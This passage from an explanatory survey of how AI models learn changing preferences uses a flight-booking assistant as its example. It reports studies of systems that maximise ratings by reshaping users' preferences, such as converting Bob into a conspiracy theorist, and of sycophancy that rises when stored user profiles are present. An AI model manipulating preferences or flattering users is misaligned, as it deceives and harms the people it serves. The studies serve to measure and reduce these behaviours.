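| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | $4.60 | $6.20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 | $3.20 | $6.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 | $1.40 | $14.10 |

The best γ therefore depends on how fast her preferences change, which the assistant doesn't know in advance. At a drift of $2 per answer, 0.9 is the best of the four values, but if her preferences are stable, its error is three times that of 0.99.

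It makes more sense to discount answers by the weeks between sessions than to discount after every answer. If the traveller answers 20 questions in one evening and the assistant discounts after each, the first will count only 14% as much as the last, although she has hardly had time to change. Favouring recent sessions can still fail when the context changes, as with the holiday that follows several business trips.

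In Son and colleagues' experiments, discounting worked better than methods that ignored change, and about as well as the standard method when nothing had changed. The researchers simulated the changes, for example by switching from one automatic judge to another partway through the data, so the results don't show how fast real people's preferences drift.

An assistant can also keep the old evidence at full weight until it has reason to suspect a change. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability that the value she places on an hour has dropped from $40 to $10 since the last session. If she then takes the $240 flight over the $310 one, the probability rises to 21%, and after three such choices in a row it reaches 87%. This method discards no evidence while she behaves as before, but the assistant has to specify in advance what kinds of change are possible. She would also make the same three choices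 if she were not in a hurry on those trips, so the assistant should ask her whether something has changed before it discards the old estimate.

### People who are still learning what they like

Boltzmann choice assumes that a person knows how much she would like each option and sometimes picks the wrong one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a problem where someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, but a robot decides which one she gets. She then experiences the result, which the robot never sees.

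If she already knows what she likes and errs at random, the robot can simply give her whatever she has asked for most often. The researchers prove that its expected total loss then stays finite however long the interaction lasts. If she is still learning what she likes, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose the traveller knows that six in ten of her trips with one airline go well, and she tries a new airline on which eight in ten would. The first trip has a 20% chance of going badly. If it does, and she always asks for the airline with the best record so far, she will return to the old one and never ask for the new one again. An assistant that books whatever she has requested most often will keep booking the worse airline, and will become more confident with each booking.

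The proposed remedy is for the assistant to do some of the exploring. It occasionally books each option regardless of what she asks for, and otherwise books her most frequent request. It explores less and less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that this makes the share of bad choices shrink towards zero, as long as she asks for the option with the best record more often than any other. In the good strategies they computed, the assistant usually explored on her behalf, then watched what she asked for, and then settled on the option that seemed best.

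A person who learns badly on her own can be easy to help. Suppose the traveller asks for the same airline again after a good trip and for the other one after a bad trip. If the airlines have success rates of 80% and 60%, on her own she would keep taking a third of her trips with the worse one. But the assistant can infer from each request exactly how the last trip went, so it can choose as well as if it had experienced the trips itself. The researchers prove that this pair can match the best possible player of the bandit problem. More generally, how well the pair can do depends on how much her requests reveal about her experiences.

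These results come from proofs and simulations in which the robot has an accurate model of how the person learns. An assistant would have to guess how the traveller learns. It would also need her permission to book airlines she did not ask for, and a bad flight has worse consequences than a bad round in a simulation.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask how much an observer can infer from watching someone learn. They first assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best single option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then track the best option by assuming it is whatever she chose last, with a total loss at most one unit more than hers. This guarantee is modest, because an assistant that copies her last choice repeats all her mistakes.

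The observer cannot recover the full reward function. Once the traveller has settled on a direct flight, her bookings no longer show whether a stopover would be slightly worse or much worse. The researchers prove that for any method of estimating the full reward, there is a no-regret learner for which the error never goes away. An assistant can therefore book her usual flight with confidence and still not know which alternative to book if it is sold out.

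An observer can learn more from a learner who follows Boltzmann choice and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. Her occasional mistakes reveal how much worse the other options are, as with the noisy comparisons discussed earlier. The researchers prove that an observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards will recover the rewards by counting her choices.

### When the assistant can change what people want

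Nearly every method so far treats preferences as something an assistant observes but can't alter. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the person's current preferences are part of the state of the world, so the system's actions can change them. The designer then has to decide whether to go by the person's judgement before the change or after it.

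In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the first step loses 100 and the next two gain 200 in total, so over three or more steps the best strategy is to convert him. Maximising ratings is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the system has no separate aim of changing Bob.

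An assistant that books flights could face a milder version. Direct flights at good prices are rare and discount labels are common, so a traveller who loves bargains is easier to please than one who cares about time. If a company trains the assistant to maximise customer satisfaction over a year, praising every discount may raise a traveller's total satisfaction by teaching her to care more about bargains, even if her first few flights disappoint her.

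Always using a person's original preferences can hold them to views they have outgrown. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Serving a preference can also cause the person to lose it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant will go on encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

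Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections, so manipulation can pay off in a single step |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
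| The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| One version of the person, picked by the designer | Someone has to justify the pick |
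| Every possible version, all of whom must prefer the system to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A shorter planning horizon is a partial remedy. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, and an assistant that optimises one booking has no reason to cultivate a taste for bargains whose benefit would come next year. But a system with a short horizon can also miss later harm. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement immediately but damages their trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it when a longer horizon would have ruled it out.

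One objection is that these are tiny invented worlds with optimal strategies, so they show what an objective rewards but not whether a real assistant would discover the strategy in training. Another is that influence is often welcome, since people use a tutor or a therapist to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the same numbers can describe harmful or desirable influence, depending on the situation they are taken to represent. A formula that uses only the numbers therefore cannot distinguish the two.

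Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following the cautious rule in the last row of the table would mean doing nothing in most real situations, and that influence is unavoidable. A booking assistant, for example, has to list flights in some order, and every order makes some of them look better. They propose to accept influence but limit it. One constraint limits how much conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments. Another requires that the person not regret the outcome later.

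The second constraint has the same weakness as judging by the person's final preferences, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with further limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Their proposal is a sketch with no experiments, and most of the quantities it limits would be hard to measure. It does suggest a workable practice for an assistant over repeated sessions. When the traveller's choices have drifted from what she once said she wanted, the assistant can show her both and ask which to follow.

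### Stored profiles and agreement

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users or flattering them when the facts call for disagreement. *PersistBench* (2026) defines and measures a form caused by memory, in which a stored belief or attribute sways the answer to a question that deserves a neutral, factual reply. For example, if the assistant's notes describe the traveller as a careful planner, it might tell her that a 35-minute connection is fine because she chose it.

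*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 students, who made 90 queries each on average. It tested five models on ten accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had written from those conversations. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

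| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suggest that the instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so personal information doesn't always cause the rise. A language model did the scoring and agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

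Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim whose validity they had labelled, and tested 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user.

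The effect fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. The average is much smaller than the increases Jain and colleagues found for some models, but the studies are hard to compare because they used different messages, profiles and definitions. Together they are good evidence that profiles can increase sycophancy and that the effect varies greatly between models. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The small effects for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that the problem isn't inevitable.

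Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings of finished answers may itself encourage flattery, because the model is rewarded for winning over the rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for a simple version of this idea. In three large sets of human comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They did not train a model on these comparisons, so a small preference could still grow during training.

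A person's agreement with the assistant's suggestions can also distort what it learns. Suppose the assistant believes that the traveller cares about duration, so it preselects the fast flight, and she accepts the preselected flight 80% of the time, whichever flight it is. If the assistant treats these as free choices with β = 2, ten rounds will typically multiply the odds in favour of its belief by about 160,000, although her answers contain no evidence either way. The assistant can avoid this error by including the preselection in its choice model. If the model predicts 80% acceptance whether or not she cares about duration, her acceptance leaves the belief unchanged. To do this, the assistant needs a record of how it presented the flights as well as which ones it offered.

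### Remedies for excessive agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a profile, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for factual correction. The traveller's preference for short flights should affect which flights the assistant recommends, but not its estimate of whether she will make a connection. There is still little evidence for such filters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy that persists in an agent's memory, leaves testing filters on what agents store and retrieve to later work, and recommends that those tests also measure how much useful personalisation survives.

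Ignoring the user's opinion would also be a mistake, because it can be evidence. If the traveller says a small airport is quick to get through, she may know. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes using an opinion as evidence from sycophancy by asking a model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. A rational model may change its estimate when the prompt includes an opinion. Any additional change when the opinion comes from the user, who is no better informed than the other person, is a sign of sycophancy.

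The tests also compared the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. This comparison requires no correct answer, so it works for moral and cultural questions. Correcting the estimates afterwards significantly reduced departures from Bayes' rule. Training models to follow the rule reduced both the departures and sycophancy. The tests covered moral judgements, cultural norms and predictions of how conversations would end, so they don't show whether the training would also counteract a stored profile.

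Another remedy is to ask for feedback later, once the person has acted on the answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 of the conversations, falling in 32 of them.

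In interviews, participants said they had tried the advice, checked it against other sources or remembered more of the context. One had relied on a chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another became more aware that the chatbot affirmed everything and decided not to take its praise too seriously. The sample is tiny, and most of the conversations were about homework. Trust was also the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change, and only barely (p = 0.045). Still, a rating given before the flight is plausibly a poor guide to how the flight turns out. Later ratings don't remove the problem Carroll and colleagues describe, because if an assistant has changed someone's standards, that person will use the new standards to rate it well.

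### Users who have to steer the system

People can also influence the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to look at something and whose impulsive side decides for how long. The system tries to maximise the time she spends. If one kind of content holds her attention longer but another is worth more to her, she can steer the system towards the second only by refusing the first, which means giving up whatever pleasure it offers now.

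Suppose a travel app can show the traveller a plain list of flights, worth 10 to her, or videos of beaches, worth 8, which hold her attention twice as long. Most other users like the videos best, so the app shows them by default. Refusing pays off only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali measures this by her effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps she takes into account, which must exceed

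value of the better content / (value of the better content − value of the tempting content) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5.

If her horizon is shorter than five steps, she watches the videos, and the app keeps showing them. If the videos were worth 9, she would have to look ten steps ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good as what she really wants.

Shirali's remedy is a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to say "not what I came for". It lets the user tell the app what she wants without refusing the videos completely. If the effort of the click counts as a loss of 1 unit, the required horizon in the example drops from 5 steps to 3.5. A button that took no effort might help less in practice, since people could press it without meaning much by it.

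The model assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the system knows how every type of user behaves. Neither assumption holds for someone who is still learning what she likes. Shirali's results are also mathematical and were not tested on real users. They still give an assistant another reason to be careful with refusals, because the traveller may be using some of them to train it, as when she turned down an acceptable flight to show her dislike of stopovers.
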